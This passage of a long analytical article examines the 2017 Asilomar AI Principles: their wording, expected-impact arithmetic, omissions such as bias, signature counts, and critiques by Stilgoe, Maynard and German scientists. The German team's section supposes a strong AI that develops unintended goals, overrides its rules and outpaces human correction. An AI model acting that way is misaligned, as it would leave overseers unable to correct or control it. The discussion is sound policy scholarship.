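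Other interviewees agreed with the wording for reasons that had little to do with danger. Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM Research, opposed assuming limits because doing so might hold back useful AI. Rossi saw no upper limit to what people and machines could do together. Ermon thought it was better to play safe, because people a hundred years earlier could hardly have imagined the present.

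Conn went further than the principle when she wrote that until there is concrete evidence, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". The signatories had agreed to avoid strong assumptions about limits, and assuming there are none is a strong assumption. Weld's complaint seems fairer as a criticism of Conn's interpretation than of the principle.

Principle 20, Importance, states only that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". In Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017), Yampolskiy said of human-level AI that "it is impossible to over-prepare for it". Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who directed the group AI-Austin, expected profound change even before AI is "advanced". Bart Selman of Cornell worried that people would trust AI too much in the short term. A self-driving car does not know that it is driving anyone,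 and people are astonished when it fails to brake. He expected this risk to shrink as machines improved, the reverse of the usual worry about superintelligence. Walsh thought the principle applied equally to steam engines, social media or fire, and that people had planned badly for those as well.

The Recursive Self-Improvement principle applies only to systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". As with other conditional rules, a sceptic can sign it without giving anything up. Read literally, it doesn't cover a system that learned to improve itself without anyone having designed it to do so. Self-copying was also a less remote prospect than self-improvement, since computer worms, though not AI, had copied themselves across networks for decades.

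Principle 23 restricts the development of superintelligence to "the service of widely shared ethical ideals", without committing signatories to building it or forbidding it. A person who thinks nobody should ever build it can sign on the ground that nobody will meet the condition, as can a person who wants to build it soon and believes her own ideals are the widely shared ones. Lin called this perhaps the most ambitious of the principles and noted the difficulty that everyone will claim their ethics is the best one to follow.

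### Where the drafters wrote "must"

Nineteen of the 23 principles use "should" for what people or systems ought to do, and three use "must". Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not unreasonably curtail liberty. Under principle 21, risks must be planned for and mitigated. Under principle 22, self-improving systems must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Principle 9 uses neither word and describes designers as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems.

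Technical standards commonly use "must" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. By that convention, two of the five long-term principles are requirements, compared with one of the other 18, which makes the participants look firmer about catastrophic risk than about ethics.

This reading is open to doubt. Several groups worked on the wording, and FLI's account of the drafting does not explain the choice of verbs. If the drafters had reserved "must" for the most serious subjects, they would probably have used it in principle 18, on autonomous weapons, and principle 23, on superintelligence, but both use "should".

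The verb also matters less than the words around it. Principle 13 forbids only unreasonable losses of liberty, and Principle 21 requires effort in proportion to impact, so a company can argue that a particular loss is reasonable or that the impact is small. Principle 22 has no such balancing word, which makes it the strictest principle on the list once its conditions apply. Nobody was selling a rapidly self-improving system in 2017, so it required nothing of companies at the time. A "must" about explaining decisions or handing over personal data would have affected products already on the market.

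### Principle 21 in numbers

Principle 21 joins the two agendas in a single sentence. It covers "risks posed by AI systems, especially catastrophic or existential risks", and the effort that people put into each risk must be "commensurate with their expected impact". The drafters did not define expected impact. In its usual sense, it is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Counting people, this gives:

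expected victims = probability × number of people harmed

Suppose a program already in use is certain to do severe harm to 1,000 people, say by denying them medical treatment they need. A catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive has the same expected number of victims, 1,000, if its probability is 1 in 8 million (1,000 divided by 8 billion). At any higher probability, the catastrophe has the larger expected impact. These figures are illustrative, and a severe harm is counted as equal to a death.

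| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected victims | Compared with the certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80 million | 100 | One tenth |
| 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 80,000 times |

A person who believes the first row and a person who believes the last can both sign principle 21. The first will spend most of the money on the faulty program, the second will spend nearly all of it on the catastrophe, and each can claim to be following the principle. Nobody could settle the matter by measurement in 2017, because there was no record of superintelligent machines from which to calculate a rate, as insurers do with house fires.

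The answer also depends on whom people decide to count, which the principle leaves open. If the program goes on harming 1,000 people a year for 20 years, it has 20,000 victims, and the break-even probability rises to 1 in 400,000. Longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority, would also count the people who would never be born. If there were 800 billion of them, a probability of about 1 in 800 million would balance the original 1,000 victims.

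Several signatories identified weaknesses in the sentence. In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), Lin asked what "commensurate" means. Effort could be proportional to the probability, the level of damage, or the product of the two, and these can give different answers. In the example above, probability alone puts the faulty program first and damage alone puts the catastrophe first. Lin also warned that enormous harms with tiny probabilities, such as 0.000001 percent, "break the formula every time". That probability is 1 in 100 million, which for 8 billion people means 80 expected victims, a manageable number. The problem arises when the stakes include future generations. With 100 trillion future people, the same probability gives a million expected victims, and a remote possibility outweighs most visible harms.

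Yampolskiy argued that even a small probability becomes very important when multiplied by everyone it affects, and that nothing could matter more than avoiding extermination. Multiplication alone doesn't support the second claim, because at a probability of 1 in 80 million, the catastrophe's expected harm is smaller than the faulty program's. Selman's claim was more modest: he was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero and thought that some researchers, though not everyone, should take it seriously.

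Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, objected to the rule itself. He thought people should divide their attention by how much good it would do, not by the size of the risk. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a million, and so an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, eight times that of the faulty program. Suppose also that the same sum of money could either repair half the program's errors, saving 500 people, or cut the probability of the catastrophe by one per cent, saving 80 expected lives. The money would do more good spent on the program, although it is the smaller risk. Different figures could reverse this result, but in either case expected impact alone doesn't determine how to divide the money.

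Weld and Soares had opposite objections to the principle. Weld endorsed it, asking how anyone could disagree, but was uneasy because he thought it implied that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. Soares complained that the text contained no such claim and mentioned existential risk only in passing, without giving the term any content. His replacement, which Weld would presumably have found harder to sign, described the mishandled development of machines that match or exceed human abilities as posing "enormous global accident risks".

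Weld also gave a reason to apply the principle to present systems. He thought the immediate danger came less from a system's intelligence than from its autonomy, meaning how much it can do in the world and how few constraints it has. His example was Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was far more intelligent but could not hurt anyone. A reader can therefore take "catastrophic" in principle 21 to include failures of systems with little intelligence.

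### Signatories on privacy, inequality and racing

Concerns about AI ethics and about catastrophic risk both led to support for privacy. Everyone Conn (2017) questioned for *Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data?* strongly agreed with principle 12. Weld thought sensors and machine learning would soon leave few limits on what companies and governments could learn about people. Yampolskiy expected dictatorships to target their citizens with extreme precision. Ermon contrasted "killer robots" and apocalyptic scenarios with big concrete issues such as privacy. Rossi added that people who distrust a company will withhold the data its AI needs.

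The wording of Principle 12 is narrower than this enthusiasm suggests. People should control "the data they generate", but the most revealing information is often what a company infers from that data, which the principle covers less clearly. Conn mentioned the American retailer Target, which recognised a teenager's pregnancy from her shopping records before her family knew. Banavar had seen this problem. He said that AI builds up a "persona" from people's data, with personality traits and emotional make-up, and that he wanted to control how that happens.

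A signatory's most direct argument that the two agendas need each other concerned income inequality. In Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (2017), Bengio said that misuse and irresponsible use of AI are much more likely in a violent and unequal society, and so he called benefit for all "very central to the safety question". If he is right, spreading wealth is partly a safety measure. The argument is strongest for misuse by people and weak for cases where careful, well-paid engineers specify a goal wrongly.

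The others agreed that AI should not benefit only a few, but differed on how much that requires. Weld expected AI to increase income disparity, perhaps more than other recent technologies. Yampolskiy assumed that all jobs, physical and mental, would disappear, leaving sharing as people's only means of support. Walsh thought inequality was a fundamental problem, but not one specific to AI. Banavar wanted to rewrite principle 15 so that prosperity would be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population". This is weaker than the published version, which calls for sharing the wealth itself, because a society could comply by offering everyone the chance to earn some.

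Two of the principles deal with racing. Principle 5 concerns teams that might skimp on safety to finish first, and principle 18 concerns armed forces and autonomous weapons. A footnote in Conn's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017) distinguishes the two. Weld hoped fervently that there would be no arms race, but could not find "any operational form" in principle 18. Each side in a race can blame the other and go on improving its own weapons. Selman similarly separated the question of whether states should avoid a race from whether they can. He thought the principle was mainly valuable for getting countries to discuss the question, as they had with atomic and biological weapons.

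Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quoted Musk's view that a company which does not race will be crushed by one that does. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought the race-avoidance principle would be hard to police except by people accepting it. The philosopher Susan Schneider pointed to countries and corporations with an interest in secrecy, and added that a race ending in superintelligent AI could create an existential risk. Greene explained cutting corners as selfishness, a way of saying "My private good takes precedence over the public good". Selfishness explains some racing, but a team may also hurry because it believes its rival would be more reckless, and an appeal to unselfishness would not slow that team down.

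### What the list leaves out

No principle deals with bias or discrimination, and neither word appears in the text. "Fair" occurs once, in a sample question under principle 2 about making legal systems "more fair and efficient". Describing the list as a set of principles on fairness is therefore imprecise. Principles 14 and 15 concern fairness in sharing gains, but no principle covers equal treatment of individuals by a machine.

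Principles 8 and 11 come closest to a rule against discrimination. COMPAS, a program that scored defendants in American courts, is a good test of them. Under principle 8, an autonomous system's part in a judicial decision should come with a "satisfactory explanation" that a competent person can audit. The program's maker might argue that COMPAS is not autonomous because it only advises judges. Even if the company accepted that the principle applied and published the whole formula, the racial gap in errors that ProPublica found could have remained. An explanation makes such a gap easier to find but doesn't require anyone to remove it. A critic could then appeal to human rights under principle 11, but would have to supply the rule against discrimination herself.

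Ignorance probably doesn't explain the omission of bias. ProPublica's investigation had come out eight months earlier, two founders of AI Now were among the guests, and Scott Alexander recalled that biased algorithms were on the conference programme. Signatories also raised the subject. Ermon named "privacy, fairness, and accountability" together when Conn had asked only about privacy, and Bengio warned that complex AI systems could become a tool for abusing minorities. Conn's article on racing lists "unintended bias and discrimination" among the risks of AI. FLI did not list the proposals that failed, so it is unclear whether a principle on bias fell short of the 90% threshold or none went to a vote.

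Jobs are almost as absent from the principles. The closest reference is another sample question, about increasing prosperity through automation "while maintaining people's resources and purpose". This is odd, because the conference had spent an afternoon on the subject.

The principles don't mention the environment. Principle 20 refers to "life on Earth" only to convey how large a change AI might bring, and none of the principles cover the energy, water or materials that computing uses. Banavar brought up the environment in his interview, but as a problem that AI would help people solve.

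The list also has no penalties, no body to receive complaints and no other means of enforcement. Many of the principles name no human actor, because their grammatical subject is "AI systems", "risks" or "an arms race". If an AI system turns out to be unsafe, principle 6 does not settle whether its designer, seller or owner has failed. Principle 9 comes closest to an answer. It gives designers "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral consequences of their work, but does not make them liable. Policy-makers appear only as partners in a "constructive and healthy exchange", and the list contains no request for legislation.

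Lin doubted that the field could police itself instead. Doctors, lawyers and architects have set training, licences and professional codes, so each profession can decide who belongs to it and what duties its members have. Anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, whether or not they finished school, and AI also draws people from statistics, robotics and data science who do not think of themselves as one profession. Lin considered norms much better than nothing and thought they might postpone a disaster. But he expected "a rough ride" if people relied mainly on principles for protection, because ethics alone would not stop a lot of people from doing bad things.

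## Who signed and what a signature meant

Only people invited by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could vote on the principles at Asilomar, but anyone could sign them afterwards. FLI's page has a form under the words "Add your name to the list", and CSER, the Cambridge centre, encouraged its readers to consider signing. *Hi, dear all! :D*, a message to a Stanford mailing list about technology and political freedom, also invited readers to sign. Its sender, Ceci, had signed the day before and pasted the 23 principles below the invitation.

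### The count

On 2 February 2017 the South Korean newspaper Daily Hankook reported that 816 AI and robotics researchers and about 1,200 other people had signed the principles. On 15 February Nature World News gave figures of 892 researchers and 1,445 others, a total of 2,337, which it took from the news site Inverse. Those figures were probably almost two weeks old by then, because Next INpact had already counted more than 2,300 signatories by 3 February.

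The latest breakdown of signatories, 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, comes from *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. The total of 5,720 matches the counter at the top of FLI's page. An older sentence further down that page still gives 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, more than 2,000 fewer signatures in total.

| Date of the count | Researchers | Others | Total | Researchers' share |
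|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2017 | 816 | about 1,200 | about 2,000 | 40% |
| Probably 3 February 2017 | 892 | 1,445 | 2,337 | 38% |
| Undated sentence on FLI's page | 1,200 | 2,342 | 3,542 | 34% |
| By September 2024 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | 31% |

About two fifths of the signatures arrived within a few weeks of publication. Researchers kept signing, but others signed faster, so the researchers' share fell from 40% to 31%. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* still gave the total as 5,720 in May 2026, although the form had stayed open throughout. FLI had most likely stopped updating the counter.

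The principles drew fewer signatures than FLI's two best-known letters of 2015. The letter on research priorities has 11,251, about twice as many as the principles, and the one on autonomous weapons has 34,378, about six times as many. Those letters may have been easier to sign because each made one main request, while signing the principles meant accepting 23 statements. Autonomous weapons are also easier to explain to the public.

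The Future of Life Institute (FLI) checks names to some extent. The page for its 2015 research letter describes email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. FLI counts a signature as "verified" only after an extra step, such as direct contact with the person or a public declaration that they signed. The principles page gives an address for people who think FLI added their signature in error. It doesn't define "AI/Robotics researcher", so the 1,797 could include both professors and students.

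### The names

Several signatories ran or led research at the big laboratories, including DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. Daily Hankook also noted signatories from Google, Apple, IBM, Toyota and Skype. The Skype signatory is presumably its co-founder, Jaan Tallinn.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the best-known academics who signed. Several professors explained their decision to the Future of Life Institute, and their reasons were mostly modest. Anca Dragan said in the institute's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017) that she signed "to show my support for thinking more carefully" about the technology and its effects on society. Some of the principles seemed great to her on the surface, but she worried about turning them into policies. She compared writing a law to writing an objective for a robot, because in both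 cases the writer cannot imagine every situation.

Bart Selman, asked the same question by the Future of Life Institute, pointed to the growing agreement among researchers since the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting. Toby Walsh enjoyed the change in attitude. In the institute's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), he recalled that people used to tell AI researchers they would never succeed, and now asked, "what if you succeed". Not everyone came away thinking mainly about superintelligence. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), Bengio said he had really enjoyed the economists on the first day, especially Jeffrey Sachs, and what their data showed about the effects of automation.

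Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed, and most newspapers put their names in the headlines. Other signatories included Ray Kurzweil, who worked at Google; Anthony Romero, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union; the Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven; the British technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub; and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

The list included the actor Gordon-Levitt, and the philosopher Patrick Lin thought his presence at the conference was useful. Lin had worked with military technologists for nearly ten years and borrowed their distinction between hard power, such as troops and money, and soft power, which works by persuasion. He told Conn that Hollywood was perhaps America's greatest source of soft power, and that films had shaped how people everywhere think about AI.

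It is less clear whether Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed. Both were guests at the conference, but that did not make them signatories, and neither is among the people Daily Hankook named. Altman signed a statement about extinction in 2023, but that was a different text. Anyone citing either man as a signatory of the Asilomar principles should first check for his name on the full list that FLI publishes.

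### The absentees

In a 2024 critique of the principles, the Canadian scholars Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan name those they consider conspicuously absent from the conference and the signatures: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Meredith Whittaker, Safiya Noble and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They take these absences as a sign that FLI claimed to speak for all humanity from the viewpoint of a privileged and mostly white group.

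Part of this is wrong. Whittaker and Kate Crawford were guests at the conference. DAIR did not exist until Gebru founded it in December 2021. Most of the others became prominent as critics of AI only after the conference.

| Critic | Position in January 2017 | Work that made her widely known as a critic of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bender | Professor of linguistics, University of Washington | Paper on the dangers of large language models, 2021 |
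| Broussard | Journalism professor, New York University | *Artificial Unintelligence*, 2018 |
| Buolamwini | Graduate student, MIT | Study of errors in face-analysis software, 2018 |
| Gebru | Doctoral student, Stanford | The same study, with Buolamwini |
| Noble | University professor in Los Angeles | *Algorithms of Oppression*, 2018 |

In early 2017, an organiser looking for famous critics would probably not have thought of most of these people. Buolamwini had started campaigning against biased software in 2016, and Noble had been studying search engines for years, so a more thorough search could have found them. A better test of exclusion would use people who were already well known by the end of 2016. Blue and Hogan leave out two of them, Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, and Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* had come out that September.

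Missing names on the list of signatures are even weaker evidence of exclusion, since anyone could fill in the form. They don't prove refusal either, since someone who never signed may have read the principles and rejected them, may not have heard of them, or may not sign open letters. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues published a statement against FLI's March 2023 letter, which asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but that isn't evidence that they had refused to sign the principles. Whittaker was at Asilomar and knew about the list, so if she didn't sign, a deliberate choice is more likely, though she may not have got round to it.

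Blue and Hogan have a stronger point about the drafting. The wording was final by the time the public could sign. A critic of biased software who found the list in February could only sign a text with no principle on bias or stay away. The roughly 160 people at the conference could have changed the text, and FLI had chosen them. Romero, Crawford and Whittaker were there, so it is an exaggeration to say that the conference did not represent the interests of disadvantaged groups at all. The complaint that the principles do not reflect those interests is much more accurate.

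### What people agreed to by signing

The wording on FLI's form is "demonstrate your support for this open letter", and the 23 principles contain no promise by the signatories to do anything. A person can support the principle that an arms race should be avoided without taking on any task. Signing therefore involved less than Blue and Hogan suggest when they describe the principles as "a voluntary commitment on the part of its signatories".

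For the same reason, a signature almost certainly had no legal effect. A contract needs parties who intend to be bound and terms definite enough for a court to apply, and the principles have neither. If a company had advertised that its products met the principles, a consumer regulator might have required that claim to be true, but an employee's name on a web page is not such a claim.

People signed as individuals, with their employers listed only as affiliations. Hassabis's signature did not bind DeepMind or its owner, Google, and would not have bound his successor. Blue and Hogan write that thousands of "individuals and organizations" have signed, but FLI sorts its signatories into researchers and others, with no category for organisations. Headlines about companies endorsing the principles are therefore overstated, unless a company separately announced its endorsement.

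A personal signature could still matter inside a company. Lin thought that ethics came from the top, and that employees of a bad chief executive would naturally do bad things. On that view, the signature of a laboratory's head counts for more than those of a hundred of its engineers. Lin also thought engineers had a moral responsibility, because they create the products and their choices build values into them. He mentioned health apps from Silicon Valley that did not track women's periods because the man who programmed them had not thought of it. An engineer who had considered principle 14, on benefiting as many people as possible, might have noticed the omission.

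People had to sign the whole list or none of it. Participants at the conference had voted on each principle separately, but the web form had no box for reservations. Someone who cared about privacy and considered superintelligence a fantasy could not sign only principles 1 to 18. The 5,720 signatures therefore don't measure support for strict controls on self-improving AI, and nobody knows how many people would have signed the long-term items alone or a list without them.

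The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the field supported the principles, because a petition counts only supporters. The 90% rule, by contrast, compared supporters with everyone who answered the survey. Suppose 10,000 researchers read the list and 1,797 signed. Support would be 18% if all the others disagreed, and close to 100% if they all agreed but did not bother to sign. The total is still evidence that many people in the field found the text acceptable.

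Signatories had no further duties, and FLI did not ask them to report on their work or renew their signatures. If a researcher signed in February 2017 and their employer then sold courts a scoring program that could not explain its scores, contrary to principle 8, no body would investigate. The researcher might also have had no say in the sale. A colleague or journalist could point to the signature, but embarrassment was the only sanction. It works best on famous people and when the principle is clear. Principle 8 is fairly clear, but it would be hard to embarrass anyone with principle 1, because people generally think their own AI is beneficial.

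Lin doubted even this much. He told Conn that he would have been more optimistic a year earlier. Since the American elections of November 2016, he had worried that the rule of law was eroding, and he saw little point in talking about ethics if the rule of law no longer mattered.

### Signing without expecting superintelligence

Kurzweil and LeCun both signed the principles. Kurzweil is known for predicting that the singularity, or intelligence explosion, will come in 2045. LeCun thought that human-level AI was a long way off. In October 2017, nine months after the conference, he told the technology site The Verge that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. He didn't object to people thinking about very capable machines, but he saw no danger from them in the near or medium term.

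This is consistent with signing, since the long-term items are conditional and none of the 23 principles contains a date or a probability. Capability Caution probably didn't trouble LeCun, because he was trying to raise AI's limits himself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld called LeCun's Asilomar talk on extending deep neural networks into complete agents a highlight.

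Bengio and LeCun both signed the Asilomar principles, including principle 21, which mentions "existential risks", but by 2023 their disagreement was public. Fortune (2023) reported that two of the three "godfathers of A.I.", Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, saw the technology as a potential source of humanity's downfall. LeCun was the third. Bengio and Hinton both signed that year's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* notes that "leaders from Meta have not signed", and LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

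## How the principles were received, 2017 to 2024

### The press of early 2017

Most journalists who covered the principles in early 2017 presented them as a defence against dangerous machines. In Newsweek, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (Cuthbertson, 2017) reported that the two men had pledged support for principles "to protect mankind from machines". Only one of the 23 principles they signed, number 18, concerns an arms race.

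In an article dated 31 January, Cuthbertson reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published the open letter on Monday (30 January). FLI's post about the drafting is dated almost two weeks earlier, so FLI may have published the post first and the letter later. The burst of coverage at the end of the month makes 30 January the more likely date for the letter.

Several writers compared the principles to the Three Laws of Robotics by the science fiction author Isaac Asimov. Under these laws, a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. New Atlas called the Asilomar list an extended version of the laws. The comparison is misleading because Asimov's laws are rules for robots, while the Asilomar principles are for the people who build and use AI. Asimov also ranked his laws, whereas the participants at Asilomar didn't say which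 principle takes priority when two conflict.

Gizmodo also opened with Asimov. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a short notice under Gizmodo's headline, *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. The news site Inverse ran Grebey's report under the line "Follow these guidelines and maybe artificial intelligence won't kill us all". The report began with the film *Terminator* and ended with Skynet, the film's murderous computer network. ScienceAlert opened with the idea of robots overthrowing people and picked out principle 23, on superintelligence, as perhaps the most telling.

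The journalists wrote very little about privacy and shared benefit. The table covers only their own text, not the full list of principles, which Grebey and ScienceAlert both reprinted.

| Article | Main images | Privacy | Sharing of AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | Asimov, apocalypse | The words "data rights" | Nothing on principles 14 and 15 |
| Grebey | *Terminator*, Skynet | "Data rights", in a quotation from FLI | Nothing |
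| ScienceAlert | Robot takeover | Nothing | One sentence, and a quotation of principle 23 |
| New Atlas | Asimov, "doomsday scenario" | One sentence | One sentence on automation, and a quotation of principle 23 |

These four articles are a small sample of the press, and some coverage was calmer. GeekWire thought the principles "hew closely to common-sense cautions", though it also reported Musk's tweets about connecting AI to the human brain. But alarming coverage continued. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (The New York Times, June 2018) described the Asilomar meeting as an episode in a quarrel between two billionaires. Even an academic article on the principles, by Garbowski (2018), cites news reports of Hawking's and Musk's warnings before it presents the list.

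The attendees Gizmodo interviewed were more measured than its headline. The philosopher Patrick Lin said the principles came from "a perfect storm of influences". He said the participants' job was much harder because they were setting standards for a field with no cohesive identity. He thought AI would change far more than the decisions it automates, as electricity did more than replace candles. He wanted some norms early, because otherwise a market fixated on efficiency and profit would shape the technology. He also warned that aligning an AI perfectly with the wrong values would produce a terrible technology, or even a weapon.

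Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to organise the meeting, told Gizmodo that no current AI system was going to "go rogue" and that it was important for people to know this. But he thought it would be naive to expect the world to stay much the same if machines one day matched the smartest people. He said people should take AI's risks more seriously as it becomes more capable, and should rely on clear forecasts rather than hype from the press, industry or researchers. To illustrate principle 16, on delegating decisions, he described following Google Maps into a traffic jam behind a mudslide. He sat there for an hour while the app still estimated 48 minutes for the whole trip, then ignored it and drove home another way.

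Gizmodo doubted that competing companies would be open about their research. Aguirre agreed that this was difficult but had some hope for the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded a few months earlier. Companies might gain more from cooperating there than they would lose by sharing what they knew.

### Stilgoe and Maynard: a closed discussion

Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University, who both study how societies manage new technologies, responded within days in a February 2017 Guardian article, *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*. They had little quarrel with the list's content but objected that an invited group had written it in private, when the subject concerned everyone.

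FLI invited Maynard and Stilgoe onto its podcast that November, with Ariel Conn as host. The principles don't come up in the published transcript, Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), but much of the conversation bears on them. Stilgoe said that when scientists gather to assess a risk, they usually frame it so that the solution is scientific or technical. He noticed that people discussing superintelligence normally answered "more AI not less AI", expected engineers to deliver it, and gave politicians little role.

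This fits some of the principles better than others. Principle 22 calls for "safety and control measures" on self-improving systems, which sounds like a job for engineers. Principle 18, on autonomous weapons, is in effect addressed to governments. Stilgoe himself was optimistic about the campaign against such weapons because it called on the people who control armed forces to act.

Maynard called himself something of a cynic about projections of superintelligence. He said that putting "millions upon millions of dollars" into a hypothetical threat at the expense of algorithmic bias was "a risk balance that doesn't make sense to me". Stilgoe agreed that the balance had tipped far too much towards the speculative and long-term. Neither gave total spending for either kind of work, and FLI's 2015 grants had funded both. Maynard acknowledged a little later that there was also a lot of action on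 nearer issues such as autonomous weapons.

Stilgoe said that with new technologies, people typically know almost nothing about how likely the various outcomes are, or even what outcomes are possible. This raises a harder problem for the Asilomar list, because principle 21 depends on "expected impact", which nobody can work out without a probability. The people applying the principle will then have to choose a number, and Maynard said that organisations tend to define risk in ways that suit them. His example was the maker of an expensive drug with few side effects, who can honestly call it low-risk as long as nobody counts the fact that only a few rich people will ever get it.

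Stilgoe thought the word "risk" leaves out the harm that technology does when it works. Technologies usually benefit the powerful most, even when they also help the worst off. The Asilomar participants had partly anticipated this point, because principles 14 and 15 concern how benefits are distributed, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Some of what the two men said supports the long-term items. Stilgoe repeated the saying that people overestimate the effect of technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Henry Ford could not have pictured the world his cars would make in 50 years, but Stilgoe thought that car makers who had talked to regulators and civil society could have anticipated some of it. He said that people should look ahead to prepare for the future, and that it didn't matter much whether their predictions came true. A supporter of principle 20, which calls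 for planning and care in proportion to what advanced AI might change, could make the same argument.

Conn gave only mild replies. She counted growing inequality as a risk and was not convinced by technologists who feared that telling the public about risks would stop their research. Maynard thought their fear mostly unfounded, because the public usually finds a new technology interesting and gets on with life. In his view, people get angry when they learn afterwards that someone hid a danger from them.

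Aguirre had come closer to answering the complaint about the closed meeting. He told Gizmodo that FLI hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" while grounding the process in the knowledge of the people who build AI. The guest list, which included economists, lawyers and a civil liberties campaigner, supports him to some extent. But Stilgoe and Maynard wanted people without an invitation to have some control over how the technology develops, and after the conference FLI offered the public only a form for signing the finished text.

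### The German scientists: too weak on strong AI

The Federation of German Scientists, which traces its origin to a 1957 warning against nuclear armament by 18 physicists in Göttingen, criticized the list from the opposite side. Its research team on digital technology, Bartosch and colleagues, went through the principles one by one in June 2018. Their main concern was "strong" AI, which can learn anything and develop by itself, roughly what others call AGI. They thought its arrival was probable but hard to date, and considered it a threat to humanity alongside nuclear war, climate change and genetic engineering. A German government commission they cite held that strong AI was not feasible in the foreseeable future.

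They described three ways in which strong AI could become dangerous. It might harm people as a side effect of pursuing a goal they had given it. Someone might build it to destroy, as with autonomous weapons. Or it might develop abilities nobody intended and set its own goals. They argued that people, who learn more slowly than the machine, would at some point be unable to follow its improvements or correct it, so all the important safeguards had to be in place beforehand.

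This argument rests on the precautionary principle, which the team took from European Union law and from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas wanted people to start every decision from its possible bad consequences, a method he called the "heuristics of fear". In their conclusion, the team reversed the 90% rule, as did their co-author Malte Rehbein.

Bartosch and colleagues argue that strong AI is probable, but their argument doesn't need that premise. A precautionary rule applies if the danger is more than negligible, so a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred could accept their conclusion.

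They objected to each of the long-term items:

- Principle 19, Capability Caution, avoids drawing "red lines" that nobody may cross.
- Principle 20, Importance, leaves open what counts as appropriate care. It also takes for granted that people may change the history of life on Earth in ways they can't foresee.
- Principle 21, Risks, demands efforts, and efforts can fail.
- Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement, has suitable wording but lets work on strong AI continue under controls, and a complete ban does not come up.
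- Principle 23, Common Good, sets conditions for superintelligence without asking why anyone should want to allow it.

Principle 19 is about how capable AI could become, and the objection to it confuses this with red lines, which limit what people may do. Someone who refuses to assume a ceiling on AI's abilities has, if anything, more reason to want red lines.

Their objection to principle 21 is much stronger. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and careful work reduces this to 1 in 1,000. The developers can say that their effort was commensurate with the danger, although the remaining expected toll is 8 million deaths. Bartosch and colleagues held that any such risk that is not negligible should immediately trigger every measure needed to avert it. Their rule would stop the project. But they did not define "negligible", so two people who accept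 the rule could still disagree about a risk of one in a million.

They asked what the "widely shared ethical ideals" in principle 23 might be. Being rich and following religious rules to the letter are both widespread ideals in parts of the world. A woman's right to an abortion and the protection of unborn life each have more than a billion supporters.

In considering whether a ban on strong AI would work, the team listed technologies that some societies had given up, including nuclear power, biological and chemical weapons, and the gases that damage the ozone layer. They admitted that societies had usually done this only after the harm had occurred, and that other countries sometimes took advantage of the one that abstained. Both admissions weaken the case that a ban would work, especially the first, because the team believed people would not get a chance to correct strong AI after the harm.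 They replied that the difficulty of a ban could not excuse gross negligence.

They went beyond listing values and recommended the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the legal basis, a strengthened and binding precautionary principle, and international rules that could include moratoria. Companies would have to complete safety assessments, with extensive testing in realistic scenarios, before putting a system on the market. State-controlled institutions would store source code, design data and training data so that people could investigate faults years later. The team supported a German and French proposal at the United Nations as a first step towards banning autonomous weapons, and leaned towards a general ban on AI in court proceedings.

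One recommendation conflicts with the rest of the paper. The team wanted developers to program ethical principles irrevocably into every AI system, so that it could not harm anyone under any conceivable circumstances, and noted that this agrees with Asimov's laws. But earlier in the paper they asked who could guarantee that a strong AI would not override its rules, and used the example of abortion to show how little people agree on what counts as harm.

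The team called the list an "excellent starting point" for discussion and credited it with early effects, including a call by about 60 scientists to boycott the Korean university KAIST over its work with an arms manufacturer. That credit is doubtful, because campaigners against autonomous weapons had been organising since before the Asilomar meeting and would have had reason to protest anyway.

### Value statements by experts

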